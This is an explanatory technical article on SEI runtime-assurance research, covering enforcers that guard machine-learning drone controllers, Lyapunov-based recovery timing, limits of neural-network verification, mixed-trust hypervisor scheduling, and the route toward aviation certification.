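De Niz and colleagues tested both kinds of enforcer on a Parrot minidrone in their laboratory. A person steered the drone with an Xbox controller through a laptop, while six cameras tracked reflective dots on it. The person stood in for a machine learning algorithm, because engineers cannot model either one's behavior in advance.

The logical enforcer called Z3 during the flight. The team cached earlier results to speed up these calls, but never obtained a guaranteed worst-case execution time. When Z3 took too long, the temporal enforcer made the drone hover, and the drone stayed inside the fence. As the team improved the caching, the temporal enforcer intervened less often.

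The test shows why a fast average response time is not enough, and that the two enforcers can compensate for each other. It is limited evidence of reliability, since de Niz and colleagues report neither the number of flights nor the number of interventions. Z3 is also a large program for a safety-critical component. The temporal enforcer protects against a late answer from Z3, but a wrong answer would go straight to the motors. In 2017 de Niz still listed verification of the logical enforcer and the default action as future work.

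### Lyapunov functions and recovery between checks

The induction establishes safety at each check but not between checks. This gap is harmless for a drone in a rectangular fence, because the drone cannot leave and return within one straight movement. The gap matters more for stability, since bad commands can take only a fraction of a second to tip a quadcopter too far to recover.

The group later addressed this with a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state. The number is zero at a target state, such as hovering at a fixed point, and falls steadily toward zero while a trusted controller is flying. In *Runtime-Assurance for AI*, De Niz (2020) compares the function to a cone with the target at the bottom.

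*Design of Software Rejuvenation for CPS Security Using Invariant Sets* (Romagnoli, Krogh and Sinopoli, 2018) gives the detailed method. Krogh, one of the designers of Simplex, was by then at the SEI. The three considered a drone whose software an attacker might have taken over undetected. The drone regularly reloads a clean copy of its software. A trusted controller then brings it close to the target before the mission software resumes.

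Their function is $V(x) = x^{T}Px$, where $x$ lists the drone's deviations from the target in position, orientation and velocity, and $P$ is a matrix that weights them. The safe set contains all states with $V(x) \le 1$. A smaller inner set contains those with $V(x) \le \epsilon$. The method needs two calculations:

1. **How long recovery takes.** Under the trusted controller, $V$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\gamma t}$, where $\gamma$ depends on the controller. The drone therefore gets from anywhere in the safe set to the inner set within $-\ln(\epsilon)/\gamma$ seconds.
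2. **How long misbehavior can last.** Starting from the inner set, the engineers calculate every state that any allowed sequence of commands could reach. They find a length of time for which all these states stay inside the safe set.

If the trusted controller always takes over within that time, the drone never leaves the safe set, whatever the attacker does. Romagnoli and colleagues found that a simulated quadcopter with $\epsilon = 0.01$ could tolerate 0.37 seconds of arbitrary commands. Reloading the software took 0.1 seconds of that time, leaving 0.27 seconds for the mission.

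This approach severely restricted the drone, which had to limit its roll and pitch torque to about a fifteenth of the normal maximum whenever the mission software was in control. Because $V$ is quadratic, the inner set was only a tenth as wide as the safe set. The safe set extended at most 2 meters horizontally from the hover point, so the drone had to return to within 20 centimeters of that point in each cycle.

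De Niz applied the same reasoning to enforcers, treating the time between checks as the period of possible misbehavior. The analysis has to show that the drone is still in the cone when the enforcer next runs and that the enforcer's recovery action keeps it there. For a moving drone, engineers define a series of waypoints, each with its own safe set, and check the transitions between them.

More recent work outside the SEI lets the enforcer intervene between checks instead. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) uses equations of motion to predict when a car will get too close to the one ahead. In its cruise control example, the controller issues commands once a second, but the enforcer inserts a command to slow down at 10.67 seconds, before the next regular check.

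### Enforcing learning-enabled components or verifying them directly

De Niz's 2020 presentation recommends enforcers for neural networks that keep learning and direct verification for those that have stopped. He gives two examples of direct verification:

- Reluplex, which Guy Katz and others published in 2017, verifies networks whose neurons output either zero or their input, whichever is larger. Each neuron is therefore in one of two modes, and within each mode its behavior is linear. Reluplex turns the network into linear constraints and searches the combinations of modes for an input that violates the property. Its developers applied it to an aircraft collision-avoidance system.
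- Verisig, which Radoslav Ivanov and others published in 2019, verifies a network together with the machine it controls. It translates the network into equations of the same kind as those for the machine's motion, then calculates which states the combined system can reach.

Enforcers are also useful for many networks that have stopped learning. The number of combinations of modes can double with each neuron, so a network with 300 neurons could have $2^{300}$ combinations. Reluplex can skip most of these, but large networks are still too large to verify. In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the National Academies, which advise the US government, judged current methods to be "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models.

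The choice of property also limits neural network verification. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), researchers most often study local robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's classification. A network can be locally robust around an image it misclassifies. An enforcer does not need a definition of correct classification, because it checks only the physical effect of the resulting command.

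### When the enforcer's information is wrong

The main objection to enforcers is that they depend on a correct estimate of the machine's state and a correct model of its physics. If either is wrong, the enforcer may allow a dangerous command even though its code is correct. Suppose the sensors in the geofence example place the drone 1 meter farther inside the fence than it is. The enforcer then acts 1 meter too late, and the drone can end up 0.9 meters outside.

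Engineers can allow for such errors if they know how large the errors can be. An enforcer that acts within 3.5 meters of the fence instead of 2.5 tolerates a position error of 1 meter. Engineers can also include the effects of the strongest expected wind in $R_P(\alpha, s)$. This makes the enforcer intervene earlier and leaves the drone less room to fly.

No such margin helps if the perception software misses a pedestrian altogether. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) warn that "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model." They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle in Arizona in March 2018. The car's sensors first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash, but its software kept changing the classification between vehicle, bicycle and other, so it never worked out the pedestrian's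 path. An enforcer using the same information could have allowed the command to keep driving.

The objection does not apply equally to all requirements. A conventional navigation system can determine whether a drone is inside a geofence without machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore consider a geofence a case where engineers can fully assure the guard. They also suggest changing the task to make this possible, for example by giving a driverless shuttle its own track instead of a shared road. The SEI's minidrone tests were an especially favorable case because external cameras supplied the drone's position.

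For a car in traffic, one option is a simple backup, such as automatic emergency braking, that uses only conventional software. However, Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which current braking systems gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against sideways collisions at intersections.

Another option is a second perception system with different software or training data. This probably helps, but some scenes are hard for any system to interpret, so engineers cannot assume that the two systems fail independently. If each failed once in 10,000 cases, both may fail together more often than the once in 100 million that independence would imply.

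The National Academies accept that learned perception "will never be perfect" and recommend that machines act more cautiously when they are uncertain. If a car cannot identify an object 100 meters ahead, it should slow down and get a better look. An enforcer could apply this idea by permitting only commands that are safe for every plausible interpretation of the scene. It would then need accurate uncertainty estimates from the perception system. The National Academies note that their accuracy depends partly on how well the training data represent unfamiliar situations, which engineers cannot check before deployment.

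In *Assurance and Security for AI CPS*, De Niz (2022) addresses a narrower problem, the loss of a sensor. In his example, a vehicle can brake at 10 meters per second squared. Its lidar, a laser sensor, detects obstacles 20 meters away, which allows a top speed of 20 meters per second. Its sonar detects them only 5 meters away, which allows 10 meters per second. If the lidar fails, the vehicle brakes to 10 meters per second and then switches to an enforcer designed for the sonar. Slowing down takes 15 meters, so if the last lidar reading showed 20 clear meters, the remaining 5 are just enough to stop, with no allowance for reaction time. The vehicle also has to detect that the lidar has failed, so plausible but wrong readings would not trigger the switch.

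## Protecting the enforcers with a hypervisor, and the route to defense use

Proving an enforcer correct is of little use if other software on the same processor can overwrite it or stop it from running. *Mixed-Trust Computing for Real-Time Systems* (de Niz, Andersson and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines a trusted component as one that has been verified and that unverified software cannot interfere with.

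*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a way to bypass DATUM, an existing safety monitor that checks messages from a ground station to a drone and can block harmful ones, such as an order to open the parachute while the drone is climbing. An attacker who gets in through unverified code, such as a network driver, can reroute messages inside the drone around the monitor.

One solution is to isolate trusted software completely from other software, as small verified systems such as seL4 and CertiKOS do. De Niz and colleagues call this disjoint-trust computing. Only trusted code can then perform a critical function, so a machine learning program could not steer a car, for example. Engineers would have to write and verify a separate program for steering, which may be impossible. Mixed-trust computing lets the unverified program steer and protects the components that check it.

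### Guest tasks, hyper tasks and uberXMHF

A mixed-trust task has two parts. The guest task contains the unverified controller and the logical enforcer, and runs in a virtual machine under an ordinary operating system such as Linux. The hyper task contains the temporal enforcer and runs in the hypervisor underneath. The team used uberXMHF, a small open-source hypervisor. Amit Vasudevan, Chaki and others had already formally verified that it keeps the guest operating system out of protected memory.

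| Component | Where it runs | Can faulty software alter it? | Can faulty software delay it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Virtual machine | Yes | Yes |
| Logical enforcer | Virtual machine, in protected memory | No | Yes |
| Temporal enforcer | Hypervisor | No | No |

The logical enforcer has to wait for the controller's command, so the controller can always delay it. Moving the logical enforcer into the hypervisor would not prevent this delay, and would add code to the component that most needs to stay small. The temporal enforcer needs nothing from the controller, so the hypervisor can guarantee that it runs on time.

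In each period, the task works as follows:

1. The guest task wakes, and a timer in the hypervisor starts counting down.
2. The controller reads the machine's state and computes a command.
3. The logical enforcer checks the command, replaces it if necessary, and sends the result together with a completion signal. The hypervisor verifies where the signal came from and cancels the timer.
4. If the timer runs out first, the hyper task sends the default safe command.

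Three mechanisms keep the guest software from disabling this procedure. The hypervisor controls a table that determines which physical memory the guest can reach. It also has its own hardware timer, separate from the one the guest can program. Finally, the hypervisor starts before the guest operating system and keeps its own list of hyper tasks, so they run even if Linux never starts. The guest scheduler queries the hypervisor for the start of the next period, but the hypervisor never waits for a response from the guest.

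A small protected component in the guest's scheduler discards any command that arrives after the timer expires, such as the late one in the earlier obstacle-detection example.

### The five conditions

The safety argument for enforcers assumes exactly one checked command per period. De Niz and colleagues express what this requires of the software as five conditions:

- C1: Each task produces an output every period.
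- C2: It produces only one output per period.
- C3: The output comes from either the logical enforcer or the temporal enforcer.
- C4: If the output comes from the logical enforcer, the task has read the state, computed the command and sent it within a single period.
- C5: The temporal enforcer starts a set time $E$ after the period begins and finishes before the period ends.

They prove that these conditions are necessary and sufficient to keep the machine's behavior within their model, even when an intruder can change code and data, or delay, block and multiply commands. The proof also covers accidental bugs, because a stray write to memory has the same effect as a deliberate one.

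The researchers show that the conditions are necessary by dropping them one at a time. Without C2, a task could send two commands in one period, but the model predicts only where one command leads. Without C4, a command chosen for one position could reach the motors after the temporal enforcer had already moved the drone elsewhere. They show that the conditions are sufficient by going through the intruder's options. If the intruder blocks a command, C1 and C3 ensure that an enforcer supplies one. If the intruder adds an unsafe command, C3 prevents it from reaching the motors unchecked.

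The theorem assumes that its conditions hold. To show that a particular computer satisfies them, the team relied on the verified memory isolation of uberXMHF, on arguments about the design and on tests. The 2019 paper also assumes that engineers have separately shown that the logical enforcer and the component that discards late commands are correct.

### When the hyper task has to start

The hyper task should wait as long as possible, to give the guest task time to finish, but must still meet the deadline. Its starting time is therefore

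$$E_i = D_i - R_i,$$

where $D_i$ is the deadline and $R_i$ is the hyper task's worst-case response time, the longest it can take from the moment its timer runs out until it finishes.

Hyper tasks always take precedence over guest tasks, so only other hyper tasks can delay them. Once a hyper task starts, it runs to the end without interruption. The SEI chose this rule because tools for verifying code that can interrupt other code are still immature. A hyper task may therefore have to wait for one lower-priority hyper task that has just started, as well as for all those with higher priority. If $\kappa C_j$ is the worst-case execution time of hyper task $j$, the longest wait $w_i$ is the smallest solution of

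$$w_i = \max_{j \in \text{lower}} \kappa C_j + \sum_{j \in \text{higher}} \left(\left\lfloor \frac{w_i}{T_j} \right\rfloor + 1\right)\kappa C_j, \qquad R_i = w_i + \kappa C_i.$$

The expression in parentheses counts how many times hyper task $j$ can become ready during the wait. Here is an invented example with two tasks, where task 1 has the higher priority:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Period and deadline | 100 ms | 200 ms |
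| Guest execution time | 30 ms | 40 ms |
| Hyper execution time | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Hyper response time, $R$ | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Hyper start, $E$ | 80 ms | 180 ms |
| Guest response time | 40 ms | 80 ms |

Each hyper task may have to wait 10 ms for the other and then needs 10 ms itself, so $R$ is 20 ms for both.

Guest tasks 1 and 2 must finish by 80 and 180 ms, respectively. Guest task 1 may wait 10 ms for hyper task 2 and then run for 30 ms, finishing at 40 ms. Guest task 2 takes longest if it wakes just as hyper task 1 starts. Hyper task 1 runs for 10 ms, and guest task 2 then runs until 20 ms, when the next period of task 1 begins. Guest task 1 preempts it until 50 ms, and guest task 2 finishes at 80 ms. Both guest tasks finish well before their hyper tasks would have to start.

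If a guest task fails anyway, its hyper task still finishes by the deadline. The guest tasks' timing depends on the unverified operating system, and an attacker who controls that system can make them all late, but safety depends only on the hyper tasks. *Toward Precomputation in Real-Time Mixed-Trust Scheduling* (de Niz, Andersson and colleagues, 2020) explains that the guest analysis is meant to ensure progress, so that a car gets somewhere instead of braking constantly.

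### How much of the processor the guarantee costs

In 2019 the team tested the analysis on randomly generated task sets, with 100,000 sets for each data point. By default, each set had ten tasks and used 80% of the processor, hyper tasks accounted for a tenth of the execution time, and the longest possible period was 100 times the shortest.

The share of task sets that passed began to fall just above 20% utilization, far below the 69% limit of the Liu and Layland test. When the team varied the number of tasks instead, the share reached zero at about 115 tasks.

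The main reason is that a guest task with a short period may have to wait for the hyper tasks of all the others. In the default setup, each task gets 8% of the processor and its hyper task gets 0.8%. A hyper task whose period is 100 times the shortest therefore runs without a break for 80% of the shortest period, leaving the task with that period little time to run.

These sets are probably harsher than a real drone's. The experiment makes hyper tasks longer in proportion to their periods, but an order to hover takes about the same time to send no matter how rarely the task runs. Still, the results are another good reason to keep hyper tasks very short, besides short code being easier to verify.

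The scheduling software used little processor time on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small, inexpensive computer. Enforcing a guest task's budget took 26 microseconds on average and 43 in the longest case observed, and the other operations averaged 8 microseconds or less. For a task that runs every 50 ms, 43 microseconds is less than 0.1% of the period. The team measured these times but did not prove upper limits on them.

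### Crashing the kernel on purpose

To test a complete failure, de Niz and colleagues ran two tasks with periods of 1 and 2 seconds and then crashed the guest's operating system kernel. No guest task ran again, but both hyper tasks kept running every period.

The guest part of the faster task last woke at 3.17 seconds, and its hyper task first ran at 5.15 seconds, almost two periods later. For the slower task, the gap was 3.98 seconds. The team expected these delays because a guest task normally produces its output early in a period and a hyper task produces its at the end. The machine still gets one output per period, as C1 requires.

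However, engineers have to allow for this gap when they calculate the safety margin, because the last command may stay in force for nearly two periods. In the geofence example, the drone could travel almost 1 meter between commands instead of 0.5, so the enforcer would need a margin of about 3 meters instead of 2.5.

The team also tried the framework on a drone mission. A Raspberry Pi sent a speed and direction every 50 ms to a separate flight controller running PX4, an open-source autopilot. Both computers were real, but the drone was simulated. The team caused temporary and permanent failures in the mission software, and the hyper task ordered the drone to hover whenever the guest task failed to send a command. The SEI later released a video of a drone that keeps hovering after a kernel crash, along with the code for the scheduler and hypervisor.

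In this setup, the guarantee covers only the commands that reach the autopilot, PX4. PX4 runs outside the hypervisor and has to keep the drone level and carry out the order to hover, so a bug in PX4 could crash the drone even if every enforcer worked correctly.

De Niz, Andersson and colleagues published a journal version, *Mixed-Trust Computing*, in January 2025. It is 25 pages long, compared with 11 for the original. The abstract describes the same framework, the same model of Raspberry Pi and also a drone application, so it appears to be a fuller account of the 2019 work rather than a new stage of it.

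### One core, one default action and trusted hardware

The timing analysis applies to a processor with a single active core, and the team switched off the Raspberry Pi's other cores. Switching off the extra cores is common practice in safety-critical systems, according to the SEI's *Multicore Confidence*. Cores share caches, memory banks and a memory bus, so a program on one core can slow down a program on another, and manufacturers do not document all the details. Andersson led a separate project in 2019 to verify timing without those details. Running on one core is a particular problem for machine learning software, which often needs far more computing power than one core provides.

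The default action is another constraint. The hyper task does not check the machine's state before it acts, so its one fixed command must be safe in every enforceable state. This is harder to ensure with machines other than quadcopters, because an airplane cannot hover and a car that brakes hard on a highway may cause a collision. Engineers can exclude the states where the default is unsafe, but this restricts how the machine can operate.

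De Niz and colleagues proposed a partial solution in a 2020 paper. A hyper task is idle whenever its guest task works properly, so it could use that time to prepare a better response than the default, such as an escape route around an obstacle. If it has not completed enough preparatory runs when an emergency comes, it falls back on the default. They worked out the timing of this scheme but not how to compute or verify an escape route.

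The guarantee also depends on the hardware. If the processor's memory protection or the hypervisor's timer fails, the enforcers lose their protection. Even without the perception errors discussed earlier, sensor data can be wrong. If an ordinary driver in the guest operating system delivers the drone's position, an attacker who controls that system can supply a false one, and the logical enforcer will approve unsafe commands. Moving the driver into the hypervisor, as the team did for the serial link to the flight controller, prevents this tampering but adds more code to verify.

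### From the drone laboratory to certification

Rapid Certifiable Trust, which ran from fiscal year 2020 to 2022, was the SEI's attempt to make the approach useful for military systems. Its researchers wanted to guard off-the-shelf software and to find and remove conflicts between enforcers automatically. In one SEI example of such a conflict, an aircraft has to slow down to avoid a crash but speed up to avoid a stall. The researchers tested their methods on drones in the SEI's laboratory.

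A regulator also has to accept the evidence before anyone can use such a system in regulated flight. *Verifying Drones with Enforcers* (de Niz, 2019), a slide deck that names Delta Airlines on its title page, presents each part of the method as evidence for certification: proofs about the enforcers' C code, the timing equations, the verified hypervisor and the Lyapunov analysis of the drone's motion. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US civil aircraft, had already shown some interest. The SEI's *Strategies for Moving from Waterfall Acquisitions* (2021) lists research for the FAA on the risks of virtual machines in aircraft (2015 to 2017) and on design assurance for "mixed trust environments" (2018 to 2019). That research produced reports and a demonstration of a self-adaptive network.

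Runtime assurance also has an industry standard, ASTM F3269, which ASTM International first published in 2017 for drones and later extended to other aircraft. It describes an arrangement much like Simplex, which helps the SEI's case because an applicant can point to an accepted pattern. But the standard does not certify any particular design, and the 2019 mixed-trust paper refers instead to DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, and its supplement on formal methods.

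A large aircraft needs separate analyses of timing, control, security and logic, and each analysis relies on assumptions that a change elsewhere can break. In *Large Scale Assurance*, a briefing to the Army's aviation and missile center, de Niz and Moreno (2023) propose giving each analysis a contract that states what it assumes and what it guarantees. The SMT solver Z3 checks whether the assumptions hold.

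In one example, two tasks have periods of 10 and 15, and engineers want to use a scheduling test that is valid only if the longer period is a multiple of the shorter one. The solver finds that this assumption is false. The engineers can change the 15 to 20, or the tool can suggest another test that does not need the assumption. The solver checks only how the analyses fit together and assumes each one is correct.

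De Niz and Moreno write that they were working with the Army's System Readiness Directorate to express an airworthiness plan as a set of contracts, so that engineers could trace a failed claim to the data or assumption behind it. They were also collaborating with a workgroup called Assurance Evidence for Continuously Evolving Real-Time Systems (ASERT) to model a 2020 incident in Taiwan in which three computers on an Airbus A330 failed.

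Moreno presented this work at the institute's research review in November 2024, where the SEI's *Large-Scale Assurance* (2024) still described assurance as a possible bottleneck in deploying military systems. In May 2025 ASERT held a workshop in Irvine, California, with speakers from Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Joby Aviation, which is developing electric air taxis. The keynote discussed the difficulty of using a new verification method that existing standards do not cover, since the applicant has to develop a new argument and negotiate it with the regulator.

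These papers, briefings and project descriptions describe laboratory drones, simulations, public code, research for the FAA and collaboration with Army airworthiness staff. None mentions a military vehicle in service that uses mixed-trust computing, or a certified product built on it. Unpublicized use is possible, since the SEI also does classified work, but the public evidence shows only a working demonstration and serious interest from the people who would have to approve its use.
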